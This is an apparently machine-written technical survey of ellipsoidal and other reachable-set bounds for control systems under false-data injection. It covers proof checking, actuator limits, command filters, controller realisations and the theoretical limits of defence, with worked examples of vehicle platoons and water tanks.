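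*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) checks the output of existing tools that enclose the solutions of differential equations. These tools use Taylor models, which consist of a polynomial and an interval for its error. Suppose x starts at some z between 1 and 1.25 and follows ẋ = x² for 1/8 of a time unit. A candidate Taylor model places the solution within 0.125 of z + z²t. The checker verifies that squaring any function within that band, integrating it and adding z gives a result between 0.047 below and 0.082 above z + z²t. Since these results stay inside the band, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution does too.

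Qian and Platzer extracted 17 certificates from three tools and checked them in Lean, another proof assistant. The checker proved all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. A rejected certificate does not mean the enclosure is wrong, but these rejections led to the discovery of real errors. On ẋ = x², whose exact solution is known, Flow* produced an upper bound that was too low by 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ and reported the system as safe even though it slightly exceeded its limit. The solver behind JuliaReach missed the exact solution by 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Most safety margins would absorb errors this small, but a tool that makes them cannot provide a proof.

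Each of the eight valid certificates took between 16 seconds and 31 minutes to check. This speed comes from running compiled code, so users have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its small logical core. A version in KeYmaera X took 459 seconds for the first ten of 10,001 steps in one problem.

No comparable checker appears to exist for ellipsoidal reachable sets. Qian and Platzer leave set-based methods to future work. The closest counterpart is ValidSDP, a library by Martin-Dorel and Roux for Rocq (formerly Coq). It proves polynomial inequalities, and the condition for an invariant ellipsoid is a quadratic inequality in e and a. Roux reports that ValidSDP took 0.46 seconds to prove that a three-variable polynomial about 80 lines long is never negative.

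Even with ValidSDP, the induction from one step to all time would need a separate proof. Doll and Shames (2026), in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, provide general theorems for this kind of argument, including stability theorems that cover discrete-time systems, but they do not describe a checker for matrix inequalities. Someone would have to combine the inequality check and the induction proof in one proof assistant. Doll and Shames also warn that Lean checks theorems, not definitions, so a mistake in a definition can make a false claim provable.

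### Assumptions that the check takes for granted

Even a perfect check of the matrix inequality proves the bound only for the matrices used in it. If the first diagonal entry of M is really 0.91 instead of 0.9, an adversary can push e₁ towards 0.1/0.09 = 1.11, beyond the padded ellipse's half-width of 1.005. If the limit on the action is really 0.12 instead of 0.1, e₁ can approach 1.2. For a neural policy, the check also relies on the Lipschitz constant or other bounds on the network being correct, so the program that computed them needs its own proof.

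Timing errors can do more damage. In the earlier one-dimensional plant, x⁺ = 1.2x + u with K = −0.7, perturbations of up to 1 cause a residual of at most 2. If the controller's command arrives one step late, the residual follows

e⁺ = 1.2e − 0.7e⁻ + a,

where e⁻ is the residual one step earlier. The loop is still stable, but the worst residual is now about 5.9. The original certificate remains mathematically correct, but it describes a loop without the delay.

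A discrete-time certificate also holds only at the sampling instants. Hellwig and colleagues let the state leave the invariant set between samples and use a separate condition to prove that the state stays in the safe region throughout.

### The exact extent in one direction

For a linear loop, an engineer can measure tightness by comparing the ellipsoid with the exact extent in the same direction. For an attack of unlimited length, the earlier sum for k steps becomes an infinite one. In direction l, the exact extent is

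Σ √(lᵀMᵏBSBᵀ(Mᵏ)ᵀl), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

If each actuator i has its own limit sᵢ, each term becomes Σᵢ sᵢ|lᵀMᵏbᵢ|, where bᵢ is column i of B. *On Boundedness and Unboundedness of Polyhedral Estimates for Reachable Sets* (Kostousova, 2013) gives the continuous-time version, with an integral in place of the sum over k.

In the two-state example, the terms are 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ along e₁, 0.1 × 0.5ᵏ along e₂ and 0.1 × (0.9ᵏ − 0.5ᵏ) for the difference e₁ − e₂. They add up to 1.00, 0.20 and 0.80 respectively. The ellipse for λ = 0.9 is exact in e₁, so a better bound would not help an engineer concerned only with e₁. The ellipse is nearly twice as wide as necessary in e₂, but it gives about 0.86 for the difference, which is only 7 per cent too wide.

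A computer can add only finitely many terms of the sum, and this partial sum is too small to serve as an upper bound. The ellipsoid can bound the remainder, because the terms from k = N onwards add up to the exact extent in direction (Mᴺ)ᵀl, which is at most √(lᵀMᴺQ(Mᴺ)ᵀl). In direction e₂, the first five terms add up to 0.194 and the ellipse limits the remainder to 0.012, so the true extent lies between 0.194 and 0.206. The ellipse alone gives a much looser bound of 0.37. Each further term needs only one multiplication of a vector by Mᵀ.

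### Simulated attacks on nonlinear systems

Nonlinear systems have no such formula, because the effect of one perturbation depends on the others. An engineer can instead simulate attacks and record the largest residual. Like the simulated platoon trajectories, that residual gives only a lower bound on the true extent, so it cannot certify that an ellipsoidal bound is valid.

The earlier one-state policy with remainder r = 0.1e² shows how a reasonable search can mislead. The residual follows

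e⁺ = 0.8e + 0.05e² + 0.5a, with |a| ≤ 0.2.

A constant push of +0.2 drives the residual towards the certified bound of 0.586, because the quadratic term adds to the push. After ten steps, the residual has reached only 0.479. A constant push of −0.2 makes it settle at −0.449, so someone who tested only that push and assumed the system was symmetric might wrongly conclude that 0.45 is the limit.

In most systems the certified bound exceeds the largest simulated residual, and the ratio between them shows how much the bound could overestimate the true maximum. A weak search, such as the random errors in Wang and colleagues' cart-pole test, raises this ratio and makes the bound look looser than it is. A good starting point for a search is the worst attack on the linearised loop, which an optimiser can then adapt to the nonlinear loop.

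Simulation is more conclusive when it finds a residual outside the ellipsoid, because either the certificate or the simulation must then be wrong. If the residual is only slightly outside, exact arithmetic can show which one is wrong.

### Ellipsoids compared with other shapes

The true reachable set of the two-state example has an area of 0.58, so the ellipse for λ = 0.9 is 69 per cent larger. The table compares this ellipse with a box and a zonotope. The box uses the exact extents in e₁ and e₂. The zonotope keeps the five most recent perturbations as separate line segments and encloses the effect of all earlier ones in a small box. All three sets are valid for attacks of any length.

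| Set | Half-width in e₁ | Half-width in e₂ | Largest e₁ − e₂ | Area | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reachable set | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.58 | – |
| Box | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Ellipse, λ = 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 3 |
| Zonotope with 7 segments | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 14 |

The box has a smaller area than the ellipse but gives a much looser bound on the difference between the two states, because it doesn't capture how they vary together. The zonotope is close to exact in all three directions, but the amount of data needed to describe it grows with the number of actuators and the number of steps kept. For the platoon's five states and three actuators, keeping twenty steps would require 325 numbers, compared with 15 for the ellipsoid.

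Boxes do well here only because they come from the exact extents. If an engineer encloses the set in a new box at every step, the boxes can grow without limit even when the loop is stable. Suppose M rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9, and the adversary can add any vector of length up to 0.1. The true residual never exceeds 1, and the step-by-step ellipsoids are circles that give exactly this limit. A box with half-width s grows to half-width 1.27s + 0.1 at the next step, so the half-width reaches 3.7 after ten steps and 45 after twenty.

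Kostousova proves a similar result in continuous time. If a stable two-state system rotates faster than it decays and the inputs can push it in every direction, then every box or parallelogram whose sides keep fixed directions eventually grows without limit. For some systems, even parallelograms whose sides turn with the system and touch the true set in two directions become infinitely long in others.

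Fang and colleagues' satellite test showed the same advantage of zonotopes over ellipsoids on a larger system. In *Robust Controllable Set Computation using Constrained Convex Generators*, Silvestre and Vinod (2026) combine both shapes in one representation, which can describe flat and curved limits exactly. They compare it with constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes with additional linear conditions on ξ and always have flat sides. Their test vehicle has four states, with round limits on its acceleration and on the disturbances.

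| Representation | Generators | Numbers stored | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained zonotope | 202 | 33,292 | 0.0013 s |
| Mixed representation | 126 | 11,186 | 11.05 s |

The mixed representation needed a third of the memory but took thousands of times as long. A single ellipsoid for four states needs 14 numbers, including its centre. However, Silvestre and Vinod approximate from the inside the sets of starting states from which the vehicle can safely reach a goal, so a larger approximation is better. The figures measure the memory and time each shape needs, not how tightly it would enclose a residual.

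*Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming* represents both ellipsoids and boxes as the set of points x with ‖α(x − c)‖ ≤ y, where c is the centre, α an invertible matrix and y a size. The Euclidean norm gives an ellipsoid, and using the largest absolute entry as the norm gives a box that α may stretch and skew. The method changes α continuously along the trajectory and adjusts y so that the set always contains every reachable state. It then repeats the calculation with better choices of α to make the final set smaller.

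Both experiments used ellipsoids. For a robot arm with four states, the sets from the first four iterations grew too large before the end of the ten-second run. The fifth iteration reached the end, and twenty iterations took 7.5 seconds to compute. A two-state oscillator needed 1,500 iterations, which took 23.8 seconds. Random simulations stayed inside the plotted sets, but the paper gives no ratio of the sets' size to the simulations' spread and does not compare ellipsoids with zonotopes.

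In theory, every iteration gives a valid bound, so an engineer can stop after any iteration. The proof assumes exact solutions of the differential equations for c, α and y. The experiments instead used Euler's method with a step of 0.01 and did not bound its error. For ẏ = y with y(0) = 1, that method gives 2.705 after one time unit, while the exact value is about 2.718, so a bound computed this way can be slightly too small.

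## How are these bounds used to limit what an attack can do?

An ellipsoidal bound becomes a safety guarantee when an engineer compares it with the states the system has to avoid. These often form half-spaces, such as all states in which the water in a tank stands above the rim. If the residual stays inside the ellipsoid with shape matrix Q, the largest value cᵀe can take is √(cᵀQc). The residual therefore stays on the safe side of the plane cᵀe = b, with b positive, exactly when

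cᵀQc ≤ b².

Here b is the margin between the unattacked trajectory x̄ and the dangerous states. If the states with cᵀx > d are dangerous, then b = d − cᵀx̄, and the engineer should use the smallest value along the trajectory. Suppose two vehicles have a target gap of 1 metre, which ordinary braking sometimes narrows to 0.7 metres. An ellipsoid that extends 0.9 metres passes the test with b = 1 metre, but it does not rule out a crash during braking, when b can fall to 0.7 metres.

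Each dangerous half-space needs its own test. If only a combination is dangerous, such as high temperature together with high pressure, testing the half-spaces separately is safe but stricter than necessary. When a test fails, the engineer can tighten the actuator limits, filter the commands or change how the controller uses its sensors.

### Tighter actuator limits

If every limit shrinks by the same factor, the engineer can use the scaling rule instead of an optimiser and multiply each limit by b/√(cᵀQc). In the two-state example, a limit of 0.1 lets e₁ approach 1, so keeping e₁ within 0.5 requires a limit of 0.05.

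An equal cut needlessly restricts actuators that hardly push the state towards danger. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues therefore choose the ellipsoid and a separate limit sᵢ for each actuator together. For a fixed λ, the invariance condition and the safety test are both linear in the shape matrix and the numbers 1/sᵢ², so a convex solver can handle them at once. The solver minimises the sum of the 1/sᵢ², which stops it from cutting any limit to zero.

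Their theorem also states that this gives the largest ellipsoid that avoids the dangerous states, but it does not always do so. Suppose two separate, equally damped states each have their own actuator, and states with x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ b are dangerous. The method makes s₁² twice as large as s₂², which is safe, but a ratio of four is also safe and gives an ellipse with 6 per cent more area.

The numerical example has two states and two inputs, and the squared limits on the inputs start at 8 and 10. These limits apply to the whole command, whether or not it has been altered, so the ellipsoid contains the state itself and the test doesn't have to allow for x̄ separately. The last column of the table uses the exact extent of the reachable set toward the nearest boundary.

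| Design | Squared limits | Limits | Exact extent as a share of the safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, danger if 0.1x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 | 8 and 10 | 2.83 and 3.16 | 108% |
| Separate new limits | 7.54 and 5.14 | 2.75 and 2.27 | 88% |
| Equal new limits | 5.9 and 5.9 | 2.43 and 2.43 | 87% |
| Separate limits, also avoiding 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2√5 | 1.77 and 0.76 | 1.33 and 0.87 | 87% |

The original limits allow an attack to reach the dangerous states, and the new ones leave about an eighth of the safe distance unused. For a linear plant with flat boundaries, an engineer could avoid this waste, because the exact distance an attack can push the system is a weighted sum of the limits. In the case with one dangerous half-space, the first actuator could then keep its full range, and the second actuator's squared limit would fall to 7.75 instead of 5.14.

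In the three-vehicle platoon, the squared limits on the networked accelerations fall from 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1 to 0.03, 0.05 and 0.03. The vehicles can then use the network to change their acceleration by about 0.2 metres per second squared instead of 1. The simulated attack that caused a crash no longer causes one, but the platoon takes longer to settle at its target speed.

### Searching for attacks before setting limits

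*DARIA* (Giraldo, Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues, 2020) adds a search for attacks to this method. An optimiser looks for a permitted sequence of commands that ends in a dangerous state. If it finds one, the system is unsafe. If it doesn't, the engineer computes the ellipsoid, which proves the system safe if it overlaps no dangerous half-space. If the search finds an attack or the ellipsoid overlaps a dangerous half-space, the engineer calculates new limits.

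In one example, an adversary controls the networked commands of the first and last vehicles in a platoon of four, spaced 2 metres apart, and tries to make the middle two collide. With a limit of 4 metres per second squared, it can cause a collision within two seconds by braking the first vehicle and accelerating the last as hard as possible. With a limit of 2.3 metres per second squared, this attack fails however long it lasts. But the optimiser found another attack that works in eight seconds. The last vehicle accelerates, brakes and accelerates again, which sends a shock wave through the platoon.

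The ellipsoidal bound is enough to prove the platoon safe at a limit of 1.58. The true threshold therefore lies between 1.58 and 2.3, so the looseness of the bound excludes at most 31 per cent of the usable range.

The other example has four connected tanks, each 20 cm high, and two pumps that run on 0 to 12 volts. The level in the two lower tanks should stay at 12 cm. A constant false command overflowed one tank, and an optimised attack overflowed both lower tanks. Random commands and falsified sensor readings overflowed none. The new design keeps the two pump voltages within 1.48 and 1.65 volts of their normal values, which leaves each pump about a quarter of its original range. The optimiser then found no successful attack of 200, 500 or 5,000 steps.

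The code printed in the paper omits a division by the number of actuators that the theorem requires. For two pumps, it gives limits √2 times as high as the theorem allows. The published limits still pass a direct check. Raising a pump's voltage never lowers the level in any tank in this system, so the worst attack runs both pumps at their upper limits. At those limits, the linear model predicts a level of 18.95 cm in the first tank.

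However, that model is a linearisation of a square-root law for outflow. Under that law, the level settles at 19.94 cm, less than a millimetre below the rim. The ellipsoid happened to be loose enough to cover the modelling error, but limits based on the exact extents of the linear model would have let the real tank overflow. Giraldo and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is reliable only near its operating point and suggest using several models for different points.

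They also expect tighter limits to make some systems sluggish, although they saw no problem in their own examples. To avoid this, they propose tightening the limits only after an alarm or only when the state approaches danger. With either remedy, the adversary could instead attack the software that changes the limits or falsify the measurements that trigger the change.

### Filtering the commands

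A slow plant responds much more to a sustained command than to a brief one, but a fixed limit restricts both equally. A filter can restrict the sustained command more. In the two-state example, suppose the filter passes a(k) − 0.5a(k−1) in place of a(k). It then passes a sudden change in full at the first step but halves a sustained push, and e₁ can no longer exceed 0.5. A fixed limit would have to halve every large command to achieve the same bound.

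Escudero and colleagues design such filters by convex optimisation. The filter sits between the network and the actuators and has an internal state, so its output depends on past commands. They require the plant and filter together to have an invariant ellipsoid, with the part describing the plant inside a safe ellipsoid. They also cap the H∞ norm of the difference between the original and filtered commands. This norm is the largest ratio, across all frequencies, of the size of the difference to the size of the original command.

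Their example has one process state and two actuators, and the vector of the two commands has length at most 2. An actuator is at risk when its state exceeds about 8. Without a filter, the computed ellipsoid extends beyond the safe set, so they conclude that attacks are feasible. With a filter and a cap of 0.61, the ellipsoid fits inside the safe set.

The conclusion about the unfiltered system is mistaken, because an ellipsoid that extends too far does not prove that an attack exists. Each actuator follows ẋ = −150x + 100u with |u| ≤ 2, so its state never exceeds 1.33. The bound is loose because the analysis fixes the multiplier α at 0.5. At that value the basic invariance condition gives a half-width of about 16, but at α = 10 it gives 3.7 and proves the system safe without any filter.

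The example also does not show that the filter is better than a fixed limit. Escudero and colleagues argue that it is from frequency plots, but they do not quantify the advantage. With the matrices they print, the filter passes about 45 per cent of every command at all frequencies. A fixed limit at 45 per cent of the original range would give the same bound on the state and leave small commands unchanged. Filters may still do better on a plant where dangerous and useful commands differ clearly in frequency.

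### Changing the controller's realisation

Limits and filters alter the commands even when there is no attack. Huisman, Murguia and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Controller Realizations against False Data Injections in Cooperative Driving*, avoid this for a platoon of vehicles. They start from two published controllers for a following vehicle. One uses the intended acceleration of the vehicle ahead, and the other uses the measured acceleration. Both compute the same command when the data are genuine, but false data affect them differently. They belong to an infinite family of equivalent controllers, called realisations. The one with the smallest attack-induced reachable set can be found by solving a matrix inequality.

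*Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* extends the idea to other linear plants. The engineer replaces the controller's internal state ρ with ρ + Fy, where y is the vector of measurements and F is a matrix, and rewrites the controller's equations so that its commands stay the same when there are no disturbances or attacks. This works if the sensors and commands provide enough information to calculate how Fy will change. F leaves the loop's own dynamics unchanged and affects only how noise, disturbances and false data enter, so an optimiser can choose F to minimise the trace of the ellipsoid.

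The test system again has four tanks and two pumps, but every tank has a level sensor, because two sensors would leave no choice of F. The table gives the trace before and after optimisation for an adversary who never triggers the alarm.

| Falsified level sensors | Original trace | Optimised trace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 1 | 85,360 | 75,785 | 11% |
| Tank 4 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1% |
| Tanks 1 and 4 | 85,365 | 75,793 | 11% |
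| Tanks 2 and 4 | 561,965 | 477,978 | 15% |
| All four | 1,326,004 | 1,115,141 | 16% |

The gains are modest, since a 16 per cent reduction in the trace shortens each axis by about 8 per cent if the ellipsoid keeps its shape. A smaller trace also doesn't guarantee a smaller disturbance in every state. In a simulated attack on the sensor in tank 1, the new controller reduced the disturbance in tanks 1 and 4 but slightly increased it in tanks 2 and 3. The optimisation does not include a safe region, so the engineer still has to apply the half-space test afterwards.

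The method assumes that the link to the actuators is secure, and the paper leaves actuator attacks to future work. The method could probably be adapted to altered actions, because the process disturbance in the tank example already enters through the pumps, just as a change to the action would. An engineer could replace the 0.003-volt bound on that disturbance with the action region.

### Which designs suit a learned controller?

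Actuator limits and filters work with any policy if the plant is stable without it. The bound then covers every permitted sequence of commands, whether a linear law, a neural network or an adversary produced them, so the engineer doesn't have to verify the network. The three-vehicle platoon meets this condition because its radar-based feedback is linear and the adversary cannot alter it. For an aircraft that only a neural policy keeps stable, the engineer has to limit the perturbation instead of the whole action and include the policy's response in the proof. A fixed limit adds little difficulty to that proof, since two ReLUs can represent it exactly.

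These designs guarantee safety but not performance. A policy trained with an actuator's full range may depend on commands that the new limit cuts off, and a filter changes how the plant responds to all the policy's commands. The engineer should therefore train, or at least test, the policy with the limit or filter in place.

A policy that maps the current state directly to an action cannot be given a new realisation, because it has no internal state to transform. A recurrent network has an internal state, and if the plant is linear, the same substitution would preserve the network's normal behaviour. However, the matrix inequality used to bound the attack and choose F applies only to linear controllers.

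### When no defence exists

Trodden and colleagues call a set of attacks undefendable if no control law can keep the state in the target region forever from any starting state in that region. When an adversary shares the actuators' range, their threshold, 1/(1 + ρ) for an unstable plant, applies only to the adversary's share of that range. Tightening the whole range therefore does not help, because it weakens the controller as much as the adversary. The engineer has to reduce the adversary's share, for example by limiting only the networked commands.

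Tighter actuator limits help when the plant is stable. In one dimension, even an adversary with complete control cannot push the state out of the target region if the actuators can move it by at most 1 − ρ times the safe distance in one step. For ρ = 0.9, this is a tenth of the safe distance, as in the two-state example.

The theorem also limits how long a defence can last. Suppose a one-dimensional plant has ρ = 1.2, the full action range can move the state by at most 1 in one step, and the safe distance is 5. If the adversary and the controller each have half the range, no control law can guarantee more than 13 steps. The adversary moves the state 0.5 away from zero in the first step and then cancels every command. The deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 each step and passes 5 at step 14.

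Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, remove the assumption of a shared range and allow the adversary to push the state directly. Take a real, positive eigenvalue ρ of the plant and its left eigenvector z. Let hₓ measure how far the target region extends in direction z, and let hᵤ and h_w measure how far the controller and the adversary can push in that direction in one step. If the sets are symmetric about zero and hᵤ is less than ρhₓ, no control law can keep the state in the region when

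h_w > hᵤ/ρ for ρ ≥ 1, or h_w > hᵤ + (1 − ρ)hₓ for ρ < 1.

In the stable case, the plant moves back from the edge of the region by (1 − ρ)hₓ on its own, and the controller can add at most hᵤ. An adversary who pushes harder than these two combined will drive the state out of the region. In the unstable case, the condition does not depend on hₓ, so a larger safe region only delays the failure. Detecting the attack makes no difference, because the result covers every control law that keeps to the same limits.

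The paper also treats negative and complex eigenvalues, for which the state alternates in sign or rotates as it grows. One example has eigenvalues 1.2 and −1.5, a single actuator and a disturbance of up to α in each state. No defence is possible under the formulas once α exceeds about 0.29 for the eigenvalue 1.2, compared with about 0.53 for the eigenvalue −1.5. The less unstable direction is easier to attack because the actuator has less influence on it relative to the disturbance.

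These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for defence to be impossible. For a system whose states are position and velocity, a numerical search found that defence becomes impossible at a slightly smaller disturbance than the formulas give. An engineer whose system falls below the threshold therefore still needs a certificate for a particular controller.
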